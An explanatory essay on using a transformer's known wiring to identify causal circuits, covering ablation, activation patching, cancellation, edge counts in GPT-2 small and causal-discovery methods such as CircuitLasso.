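# Using a neural network's known wiring to identify its causal circuits

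## What is a network's wiring, and what is a causal circuit?

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from many small, connected units. Numbers enter at one end, each unit combines the numbers that reach it, and a result comes out at the other end. Each incoming number has an adjustable weight that sets how much it counts. Training adjusts the weights automatically, a little at a time, to improve the results, so even the engineers who built the network don't initially know which parts do what. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the calculation itself. Much of their work is a search for circuits, which are sets of components and connections, usually small, that they propose are responsible for one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name.

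In most sciences, researchers studying causes have to infer which things are connected, but they can read a neural network's connections from a file. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this as almost the reverse of ordinary causal analysis. The investigator knows the full causal model, including every parameter, and can read every variable at once and run long chains of interventions quickly. The difficulty is that there are an enormous number of parameters, with no obvious meaning. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also notes that in one sense we already have all the low-level causal facts about a network. We still lack an account of which connections matter for a particular behaviour, and how far the list of connections narrows that down is an open question.

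### From a transformer to a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It keeps one vector for each position in the text. The components in each layer take these vectors as input and add their output to them. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

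Attention heads carry information between positions. For a given token, a head computes a score for that token and each earlier one from the pair of vectors involved. It then adds a mixture of the transformed vectors, weighted by those scores, to the residual stream at the current position (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*). Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers act on each position separately. They expand the vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and project the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model derives its probabilities for the next token from these logits.

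Components only add to the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after any layer therefore equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP layers so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The output of an attention head in layer 2 stays in this sum, so every later component at that position, not just those in layer 3, receives it as part of its input.

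A computational graph is a diagram of this calculation, with components as nodes and an arrow wherever one node's output enters another directly. Within a single pass through the model, the arrows never form a loop. Whoever draws the graph chooses its level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the two extremes: one node for the entire model, or one node per neuron, which can mean around a billion nodes. Much circuit research works in between, with attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes. At that level, a single arrow between two attention heads combines thousands of individual weights. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and some of the arrows.

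### The graph as a causal model

Statisticians describe causes with structural causal models. In such a model, some variables are set from outside, and each of the others is a function of its parents, the variables that feed directly into it. McGrath and colleagues argue that a neural network already has this form. The prompt is the outside input, every activation (a component's output on a given input) is a variable, and the code defines the functions. They add that this describes the network's internals and does not imply that a language model has learned how causes work in the world it was trained to write about.

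An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant. The experimenter sets the variable to a chosen value, regardless of its parents' values, and recomputes everything downstream with all other functions unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into that variable's node and keeps the arrows from it to other nodes.

Under the definition that Geiger and colleagues adopt, one variable is a parent of another only if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing the first changes the second. A connection whose weight is exactly zero therefore doesn't make one variable a parent of another, even though the architecture includes that connection. For this reason, it helps to distinguish three levels of knowledge about a network. The wiring is the list of which components can send a signal directly to which others, regardless of strength. The weights give the strengths.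 Functional dependence is what changes, on a given input, when someone alters a component.

A network's weights alone do not determine how its parts functionally depend on one another, because this also varies with the input. In a transformer, for example, the third token's influence on the seventh depends on attention scores that the model computes for each text. An MLP neuron may also output zero when its input is negative, and then even a large outgoing weight has no effect.

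Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies* (Poli, Pastore and Massobrio, 2015) separates structural connectivity, the physical synapses between neurons, from effective connectivity, the influence that one neuron has on another. Structural connectivity corresponds to wiring, and effective connectivity to functional dependence. The paper's term "functional connectivity" can mislead readers who move between the fields, because it refers only to correlation between the activity of two neurons, with no claim about cause. Two neurons that share an input can fire together without any synapse between them. The paper treats synaptic connections as static only over periods of less than about a minute, whereas a map of a trained network's weights stays accurate until someone retrains the network.

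### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component removes its information from the calculation by replacing its output with another value. Researchers use three main substitutes. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. An attention head that adds the same large vector for every input could therefore look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation.

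The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others, so an ablation result is incomplete unless the substitute value is reported with it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much the two methods reduced models' performance on grammar tests. The results correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the first five were close to zero, so the two substitutes were nearly the same, whereas GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. The two methods disagreed much more sharply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where circuits kept an accuracy of between 0.14 and 0.68 under mean ablation, while zero ablation made those in the larger models fail almost completely.

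Resample ablation tends to keep the model closer to states it reaches in normal use, but it adds noise. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement values from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between prompts, though the average behaved as intended.

Activation patching turns this kind of substitution into a controlled experiment. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example about factual recall. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. The experimenter measures how far this moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the test for every layer. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift must come from information about the landmark. Patching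 in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find where the model stores the language. The method cannot detect components that would behave identically on both prompts, however important they are, and the result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

The result also depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Putting corrupted values into a clean run shows which components the behaviour needs, and putting clean values into a corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it. If a behaviour requires two components jointly, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component suffices by itself, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. Copying in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit. Researchers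 can also patch a single arrow of the graph instead of a whole node, and they have automated the search over arrows.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A change in one node often reaches another by several routes. The total effect is how much the second node changes when the experimenter changes the first and reruns everything downstream. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the first node but holds all nodes except these two at their original values, so the change can travel only along the arrow between them. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the first node unchanged and sets the intermediate nodes to the values they would have taken if it had changed.

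In a linear system, where influences scale and add, the indirect effect equals the total effect minus the direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows why separating the two is harder in nonlinear systems. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when receiving a treatment that works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at the untreated level, which is none, the treatment has no direct effect. If aspirin is held at some fixed dose, the treatment does have a direct effect. A claim about a direct effect must therefore specify the level at which everything else was held. Measuring the effect at each patient's own untreated level would require observing the same person both treated and untreated. This is possible with a network because anyone can run the same prompt twice.

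Wiring can rule out any of these effects but cannot guarantee one. If no chain of arrows leads from one node to another, intervening on the first cannot change the second. McGrath and colleagues use this in their measurements, where layers that are not downstream of an ablated layer give exactly the same output as before. Even where a chain exists, there may be no effect, because a weight along the chain may be zero, a neuron may be inactive on the input at hand, or the effects along two routes may cancel.

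Cancellation is the least intuitive of these, and it can occur with only three nodes. Suppose A feeds C with weight 2 and B with weight 1, and B feeds C with weight −2. Then B = A and C = 2A − 2B, so C = 0.

| Intervention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0, B recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1, B recomputed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A set to 1, B held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A held at 0, B set to 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

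The direct effect of A on C is 2 and the indirect effect through B is −2, so the total effect is 0 even though both routes carry a signal. A researcher who ranked components by total effect would drop A from the circuit. But ablating B while A is at 1 moves C from 0 to 2, which reveals A's direct effect.

Observing the network without intervening is no more reliable. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring causal graphs from data, works through the general form of this example with random noise added to B and C. A's contributions to C cancel exactly, so A and C are statistically independent. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) explains that the same pattern of independence also fits a different graph, in which A and C both feed B and neither affects the other. Someone who knows that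 C is computed last can rule out this second graph, which is impossible from the data alone.

The example is contrived in that its two routes cancel exactly. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) shows that this happens in a linear network of this shape when the weight of the direct route plus the product of the weights along the other route is zero. If the weight of −2 were −1.9, A would have a total effect of 0.1. But an effect that small is easy to lose in a finite sample of noisy data, and training does not set weights at random. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lowered the score of the most likely next token, and lowered it less after an ablation removed the attention output promoting that token. Opposed routes therefore exist in real models, even if perfect cancellation is rare. They are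 distinct from self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Researchers in causal discovery commonly assume that cancellation does not occur, an assumption they call faithfulness. Formally, it requires every independence in the data to follow from the structure of the graph. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) states the linear version more concretely, requiring each variable to have a nonzero total effect on every variable downstream of it. "No-cancellation assumption" is a plainer name and avoids confusion with interpretability, where faithfulness means something unrelated.

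Circuit faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as a ratio of scores on some measure of the behaviour, often the difference in logits between a right and a wrong answer. The numerator is the circuit's score minus the score of the model with every component ablated, and the denominator is the full model's score minus that same ablated score. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 4, circuit faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, explains that a value of 1 means the circuit and the model achieve the same logit difference. A companion measure, completeness, tests whether ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating everything.

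The two ideas differ on the three-node network, which violates the no-cancellation assumption even though a circuit with no arrows matches its output perfectly, because C is always 0. A high score on ordinary models also doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one, since the test is run on a network that ablation has altered. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines cases in which, of two circuits of equal size, the one with higher circuit faithfulness is worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on unseen prompts.

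## What does the wiring rule out before any experiment?

An intervention on one component can change another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. In a network too large to check by eye, a computer can check every pair at once by multiplying matrices.

### Reachability from connection masks

A connection mask is a table of ones and zeros for one layer. It has a row for each unit in the layer and a column for each unit in the layer before, with a 1 wherever a connection exists. Take a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs. Hidden unit h1 reads x1, h2 reads x1 and x2, and h3 reads x3. Output y1 reads h1, y2 reads h1 and h2, and y3 reads h2 and h3. Multiplying the output layer's mask by the hidden layer's mask gives this table:

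| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry counts the paths from an input to an output, as Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*. There are two paths from x1 to y2, one through h1 and one through h2. The zeros show that x2 and x3 cannot affect y1, and x3 cannot affect y2, whatever weights training produces. Boolean multiplication replaces addition with "or", so it records only whether a path exists and leaves the same zeros. If some connections skip layers, a single table can list every component, with ones on the diagonal. Boolean multiplication of that table by itself, repeated until the table stops changing, fills in all the longer paths.

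Chen and colleagues work backward, starting from the zeros they want and searching for masks whose product has them. *MADE* (2015) had already used masks to impose a triangular pattern of zeros, so that a network predicts each input only from the ones before it. Many sets of masks have the same product, so knowing which inputs can reach which outputs doesn't reveal the wiring in between.

The same calculation works on trained weights. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the absolute values of the weights, layer by layer, which prevents routes from canceling. In the earlier three-node example, the products along the two routes from A to C are 2 and −2, which sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 4. A zero in the resulting matrix guarantees that an input has no influence on an output, while a positive entry shows only that a route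 exists.

Engineers need similar tables to speed up the calculation of derivatives in large programs, and they have found that filling one in by experiment can miss dependencies. The common method nudges each input at one representative point and treats a zero response as no dependence. *NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) gives the example of x² at x = 0, where the slope is zero although the output depends on x. The method can also miss a dependence in code that branches, when the test point falls on a branch that doesn't use the input. Sharpe instead feeds in "not a number", a special value that contaminates nearly every calculation it enters, and records which outputs it reaches. On a model of aircraft wing weight with 38 inputs and 37 outputs, this revealed dozens of dependencies that the usual method had missed. It occasionally reports a dependence that doesn't exist, such as marking x −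 x as depending on x.

Including a dependency that doesn't exist is a less serious error than missing a real one. Hill and Dalle (2025) point out in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* that derivatives remain correct when the table of possible dependencies contains too many entries, and only take longer to compute. Similarly, in a search for circuits, an unnecessary candidate edge adds one more test, while an edge wrongly deleted at the start is never tested.

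### Why a transformer's wiring excludes so little

How much the zeros rule out depends on the architecture. In a convolutional network on a line of 1,000 positions, each unit might take input from three neighbouring units in the previous layer. Each further layer then widens the reach by one position on either side, so after L layers a unit depends on at most 2L + 1 inputs. With five layers that is 11 inputs, and the wiring rules out the other 989. In a fully connected network, every entry of every mask is 1, so the product of the masks rules out nothing.

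A transformer is closer to the fully connected case because of its residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) draws each term in the sum as a separate arrow, so a head in layer 2 has a direct arrow to the MLP in layer 9.

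The model's code does not compute the arrows between distant layers separately. As Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the software keeps a running total, called the residual stream, and researchers can draw these arrows because each layer's output is added to that total. They could also draw the stream as a chain of nodes, one after each layer, with far fewer arrows. But cutting a link in that chain would cut off everything upstream at once, whereas the graph with arrows between distant layers lets an experimenter block one component's contribution to one other component.

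These long arrows are common in proposed circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, arrows that bypass at least one layer made up 62.2% of circuit edges in Pythia-70m and 88.7% in Pythia-410m. We can learn little about the models from this increase, because edges picked at random would show roughly the same pattern. Pythia-70m has 6 layers, and 10 of its 15 pairs of layers (67%) are non-adjacent. Pythia-410m has 24 layers, and 253 of its 276 pairs (92%) are non-adjacent.

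### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual test case for circuit research. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Counting the input and output, that makes 158 nodes. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. The layer's MLP runs after them and receives the output of every head.

A head in layer ℓ can read the input and the 13 components in each of the ℓ − 1 earlier layers, or 1 + 13(ℓ − 1) nodes. Over the 12 layers, this adds up to 12 + 13 × 66 = 870 connections for one head per layer, or 10,440 for all 12 heads. Each head uses what it reads to form a query at the current token, keys to match against the query, and values to pass on if the keys match. An experimenter can alter any of these three inputs without the other two, so each counts as a separate edge.

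| Receiving component | Calculation | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 3 × 12 × 870 | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 13 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) | 1,014 |
| Output | 1 + 12 × 13 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups the edges differently but reaches the same total: 28,512 between pairs of heads, 3,744 between a head and either the input or an MLP, 78 among the input and MLPs, and 157 into the output. Conmy and colleagues round the total to 32,000, and so does Khadka in *MechRL* (2026).

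The formula also works for a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads. It gives 3,877,661 edges, while Bhaskar and colleagues list 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 is exactly the number of edges that leave the input node (4,800 into heads, 40 into MLPs and one into the output), so their count apparently omits that node.

The wiring fixes the direction of each arrow but rules out a direct connection between only 6% of node pairs. The 158 nodes form 12,403 pairs, and 11,611 of them have an arrow if the three kinds of head input count as one. The other 792 are all pairs of heads in the same layer. Counting the three kinds of input separately gives 32,491 edges. Each may be in or out of a circuit, which allows about 10^9,780 combinations. For one task, an automated search called ACDC kept 68 edges.

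### Layer order, attention masks and windows

The direction of the connections still rules out some causes. Within a single forward pass, nothing in layer 7 can affect anything in layer 3, however strongly the two are correlated. Layer order also limits which algorithms a small model can run. Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. In the version they describe, one head marks each position with the token that came before it, and a second head then searches those marks for the current token. The second head has to be in a later layer, and they found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

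The wiring also limits how information moves between positions in the text. In models like GPT-2, a causal attention mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so changing the eighth word of a prompt leaves every activation at the first seven unchanged. MLPs cannot move information between positions at all. If a prompt names the Louvre and the model uses that to answer "Paris" several tokens later, at least one attention head must have carried information forward, even if an MLP supplied the fact.

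Layer order and the attention mask together rule out some components. Suppose we want to explain the prediction after the last token of a 15-token prompt. The last layer's outputs at the first 14 positions cannot affect this prediction, because no later attention layer exists to carry them to the last position. Counting each head and MLP once per position, this rules out 13 × 14 = 182 of the 2,340 components in GPT-2 small, or about 8%.

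Some models restrict attention further, to a window of the w most recent tokens, counting the current one. One layer can bring in information from at most w − 1 tokens back. The next layer can reach another w − 1, because the previous layer has already added information from earlier tokens to the oldest token in the window. After L layers the reach is L(w − 1) tokens, the one-sided equivalent of the convolution above. With w = 4 and L = 3, a token nine places back can influence the current one only by the single route that moves three tokens in every layer, and a token ten places back can't influence it at all.

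As the window grows, this bound soon stops excluding any tokens. With w = 4,096 and 32 layers, the reach is 131,040 tokens, longer than most prompts. The window still limits the route, since a signal from 10,000 tokens back must pass through heads in at least three layers. If any layer has unrestricted attention, every earlier token is within reach.

### Wiring that depends on the input

A causal mask is the same for every prompt, but attention scores change from prompt to prompt, so a near-zero attention weight on one prompt isn't enough reason to delete an edge.

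A token that contributes almost nothing to a head's output can contribute much more after an intervention. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 5 and −5. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, turns these into weights of about 0.99995 and 0.00005. Now suppose an intervention in an earlier layer changes the second token's key and raises its score to 5. Both weights become 0.5, so half of the head's output now comes from a token that looked disconnected. A small change to the key would not have revealed this connection, because the weight barely responds near a score of −5, just as x² barely responds near zero.

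If a head's attention weight on a position is zero for a given prompt, and the attention pattern stays fixed, the value at that position cannot pass through that head on that prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) treat the query, key and value routes as separate edges for each pair of positions, so researchers can say which route an experiment has tested. They also warn that it is unclear whether a high attention score reliably indicates a causal connection to the model's answer.

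Softmax weights are never zero in exact arithmetic, but some functions, such as sparsemax, do produce true zeros. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) examines sparsemax in planning programs and separates two patterns of dependence. The static pattern covers every possible input, and a tool can find it by reading only the program's operations. The active pattern covers only the dependencies at one input and may be much smaller. Replacing a smooth function with sparsemax leaves the static pattern unchanged, because the program still reads all the same values before it discards some of them.

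The same distinction applies to mixture-of-experts models. These replace an MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks 2 of 64 experts, the other 62 have no effect on that token in that layer. A graph that covers all inputs still includes every expert and the arrows into the router, because an intervention earlier in the model can change the router's scores and therefore which experts it picks.

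*Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* also gives a way to calculate how much an input can change before its active pattern might change, and the same reasoning works for a router. Let g be the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected score, and suppose no score can change by more than r per unit of change in the router's input. Since one score can fall while the other rises, the gap can shrink by at most 2r per unit, so the router must select the same experts for any input change smaller than g/(2r). With a gap of 0.4 and a rate of 2, the selection holds for any change below 0.1. Ablating a whole component may well change the input by more than this, and the experimenter then has to check which experts ran.

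### The graph depends on the choice of nodes

All of these counts treat heads and MLPs as the nodes. Published graphs of GPT-2 small differ widely because other choices are possible. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a total that matches a graph in which all the heads in a layer share one input. Haklay and colleagues use a finer graph, with a separate copy of every component at each token position. The count in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) matches a graph that includes only the edges into heads from earlier heads and MLPs. The paper then splits each of these edges into 64 directions along which a head can read a signal.

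| What counts as an edge in GPT-2 small | Number |
|---|---|
| One shared input for all heads in a layer | 2,041 |
| One input for each head | 11,611 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 |
| The same, split by token position (average for one set of prompts) | about 593,000 |
| Edges into heads only, split into 64 directions | 658,944 |

A network can also be divided more finely. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) prunes individual weights as well as edges. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained an additional network to represent the MLP layers of GPT-2 small as 589,824 learned features, 49,152 per layer, which gives about 159 billion pairs of features in different layers. Because the additional network learns these features, an edge between two of them depends partly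 on that network as well as on GPT-2 small.

If a coarse graph has no arrow from one group of units to another, no unit in the first group feeds any unit in the second. But a path in the coarse graph may not exist in a finer one. For example, in a graph that ignores token positions, the MLP in layer 1 has an arrow to every head in layer 2, but once positions are included, that MLP at the eighth token cannot reach any of those heads at the third token.

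Merging positions can also change which edges look important. Haklay and colleagues scored GPT-2 small's edges on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They ranked the edges twice, once letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel and once not. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they applied a single method to different subsets of the data.

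The finest level of wiring, between neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream, can also mislead, because a missing connection there may reflect only the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the individual numbers in its vectors have no special status. Anyone could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. Suppose a neuron reads only the first of two coordinates, with weights 1 and 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees its weights are about 0.71 and 0.71, so it reads both coordinates, although it computes exactly what it did before. Such a rotation doesn't change the layer order or the attention mask.

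## Can circuits be learned from recorded activity once the order of computation is known?

Testing the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small one at a time is slow. It would be more convenient to run the model on many prompts, record what every component does, and infer the circuit from the recordings. Statisticians call the general problem causal discovery, and they usually face it where experiments are expensive or impossible. With a language model, they have the unusual advantage of knowing the order in which the system computes its variables.

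### Finding a graph without experiments

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It then deletes the edge between any two variables that are independent, or that become independent once some other variables are held fixed. Suppose X affects Z only through Y. X and Z are correlated, but among cases with the same value of Y, knowing X doesn't help predict Z. PC therefore deletes the edge between X and Z and keeps the other two.

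PC can't tell which way the edges point in a chain from X through Y to Z, because the reverse chain and a graph in which Y causes both X and Z produce the same independences. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls this a fundamental limitation of the approach. PC can direct the edges when X and Z both cause Y, because X and Z are then independent but become related once Y is held fixed.

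NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaces the independence tests with a single optimization. It models each variable as a weighted sum of the others plus noise, and looks for the weights W that minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. This L1 penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero. The weights must also contain no loops, which for d variables means

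tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

W∘W is the matrix of squared weights. Each power of this matrix sums the strengths of loops of one length, and the exponential combines all the lengths into one number. For two variables with weights a and b in opposite directions, the left side is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. The formula is smooth, so ordinary gradient-based software can handle it.

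### What the order adds

Four variables can form 543 different directed graphs without loops. Once we know their order, each of the six pairs has either an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one or no arrow, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 graphs. For ten variables, knowing the order reduces the number of graphs from about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.5 × 10¹³. The order also determines the direction of every arrow, so only one of the three graphs that PC can't distinguish is compatible with the order X, Y, Z.

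*Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Shojaie and Michailidis, 2009) shows that when the order of p variables is known, the graph can be estimated by regressing each variable after the first on all its predecessors, with an L1 penalty (the lasso). These p − 1 regressions don't depend on one another, and together they take about as much computation as the table of correlations. In simulations with 50 to 200 variables and 100 observations, this method made fewer errors than PC. When the order was shuffled, PC did better on small, dense networks.

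Regression on predecessors also works in some cases where effects cancel. In the earlier three-node example, where C = 2A − 2B and B has added noise, A and C are uncorrelated, so PC deletes the edge between them. But with enough data, an unpenalized regression of C on both A and B recovers the weights 2 and −2.

This works only because B varies independently of A. Shojaie and Michailidis prove a guarantee that requires every variable to keep some variance after all its predecessors are known. The plain lasso also requires that a variable's true parents do not predict its other predecessors too well. They remove this second condition by running the lasso twice and using the first result to adjust the penalties in the second, but the first condition remains.

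Sometimes the order does not determine the graph, even when every variable has noise. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example with three variables. A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3, and C is near 10 when B is positive and near 0 when B is negative. A and B always have the same sign, so the data fit equally well whether C depends on A or on B, and both graphs are consistent with the order A, B, C.

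### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply order-constrained regression to language models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their method, CircuitLasso, begins by running the model on a set of prompts and recording the output vector at each of several locations, such as an attention or MLP output. It averages each vector over the tokens of the prompt and stacks the results in a table H, with one row for each recorded number and one column for each prompt. The model of this table is a linear structural equation,

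H = AᵀH + ε,

where the entry A[i, j] is the weight of number i in the prediction of number j, and ε is whatever the prediction misses. CircuitLasso chooses A to minimize the squared size of ε plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

CircuitLasso rules out loops using the network's architecture instead of the NOTEARS formula. It divides A into blocks, one for each pair of locations, and fixes a block at zero unless its first location comes before its second. This makes A block upper triangular. If the locations are attention 1, MLP 1 and attention 2, six of the nine blocks are zero. The other three hold the weights from attention 1 to MLP 1, from attention 1 to attention 2, and from MLP 1 to attention 2. Supplying the order also avoids a known weakness of NOTEARS, whose good results on simulated data can depend on later variables tending to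 have larger variances.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They used 16 synthetic cases and one language task, indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would matter, and with EAP-ig, a slower refinement of EAP. The error score, structural Hamming distance, counts the edges a method missed plus those it wrongly added. The last column below gives the score for proposing no edges, calculated from the sizes of the true circuits.

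| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, all 17 tasks | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.61 | – |
| Mean error, 16 synthetic cases | 2.35 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| Mean share of true edges found, synthetic cases | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mean running time | 16.3 s | 49.1 s | 33.7 s | – |

CircuitLasso is about three times as fast as EAP-ig because it needs no backward pass through the model. The speedup depends on the setting, since the computation CircuitLasso requires grows roughly with the square of the number of recorded locations. A nonlinear version lowered the mean error to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

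Yin and colleagues correctly describe CircuitLasso's accuracy as comparable to EAP-ig's, but both methods are less accurate than their small error counts suggest. Nine of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two edges, so a method that proposes no edges makes few errors. CircuitLasso found no correct edges in four cases, compared with one for EAP-ig, and its mean error was never lower than EAP-ig's on a synthetic case. Plain EAP did worst on the synthetic networks, but the averages imply that it did best on the language task, the only realistic one, with about 12 errors compared with about 16 each for CircuitLasso and EAP-ig.

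The main reason to want a method that takes little compute is to work with features instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features each respond to a single recognizable concept. Yin and colleagues used autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer of GPT-2 small, so there are about a billion possible edges between two neighboring layers. CircuitLasso regresses each layer's features on those of an earlier layer and then regresses a target, such as a label for the sentence, on the features of the last layer.

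They ran this on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The graph linked features for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 through layer 12. We would expect some persistence like this, because the residual stream carries its contents forward unless a later component cancels them. The regression for each feature has 32,768 unknown weights and only 8,551 observations, so without the penalty it would have no unique solution.

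### Why the usual guarantees fail inside a network

The same prompt gives the same activations every time, so all the variation in the recordings comes from differences between prompts. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that research on causal discovery in linear models has almost exclusively given each variable its own independent source of noise, so that no variable is an exact function of the others. In a neural network, however, every component is an exact function of its parents. If the recordings include all of a component's parents, they explain all of its variance, but the lasso guarantee requires some variance to be left over.

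*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) shows how a deterministic relationship can make PC delete a true edge. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and X completely determines Y. Once X is held fixed, Y cannot vary, so it carries no further information about Z, and PC wrongly deletes the edge from Y to Z. X adds nothing once Y is held fixed, so PC also deletes the edge between X and Z, correctly, and the two deletions leave Z with no causes.

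Knowing the order X, Y, Z does not settle this, because the order allows an arrow into Z from either X or Y. Knowing that X has no direct connection to Z would settle it, because the arrow could then come only from Y. The wiring of a plain layered network can rule out a direct connection in this way, but a transformer's rarely can, because it has direct connections between distant layers.

The problem is not specific to PC. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) prove in *Factored Space Models* that when some variables are exact functions of others, generally no graph matches all the independences in the data. In their example, Y is the average of a list of numbers and Z is Y plus noise. Once we know either Y or the list, the other gives no more information about Z, yet Z depends on them. No causal graph can represent all of these facts. A sparse-autoencoder feature is likewise an exact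 function of the activations it summarizes.

Regression runs into the same difficulty in another form. Suppose Y = 2X and Z = 3Y, and we regress Z on both X and Y. All of these weights predict Z perfectly:

| Weight on X | Weight on Y | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

An L1 penalty favors the first row, which is correct, but only because Y happens to be on a larger scale than X. If Y were X/2, the penalty would put all the weight on X. CircuitLasso rescales its predictors to equal size before fitting, which makes X and Y identical, so the penalty is the same whichever one gets the weight.

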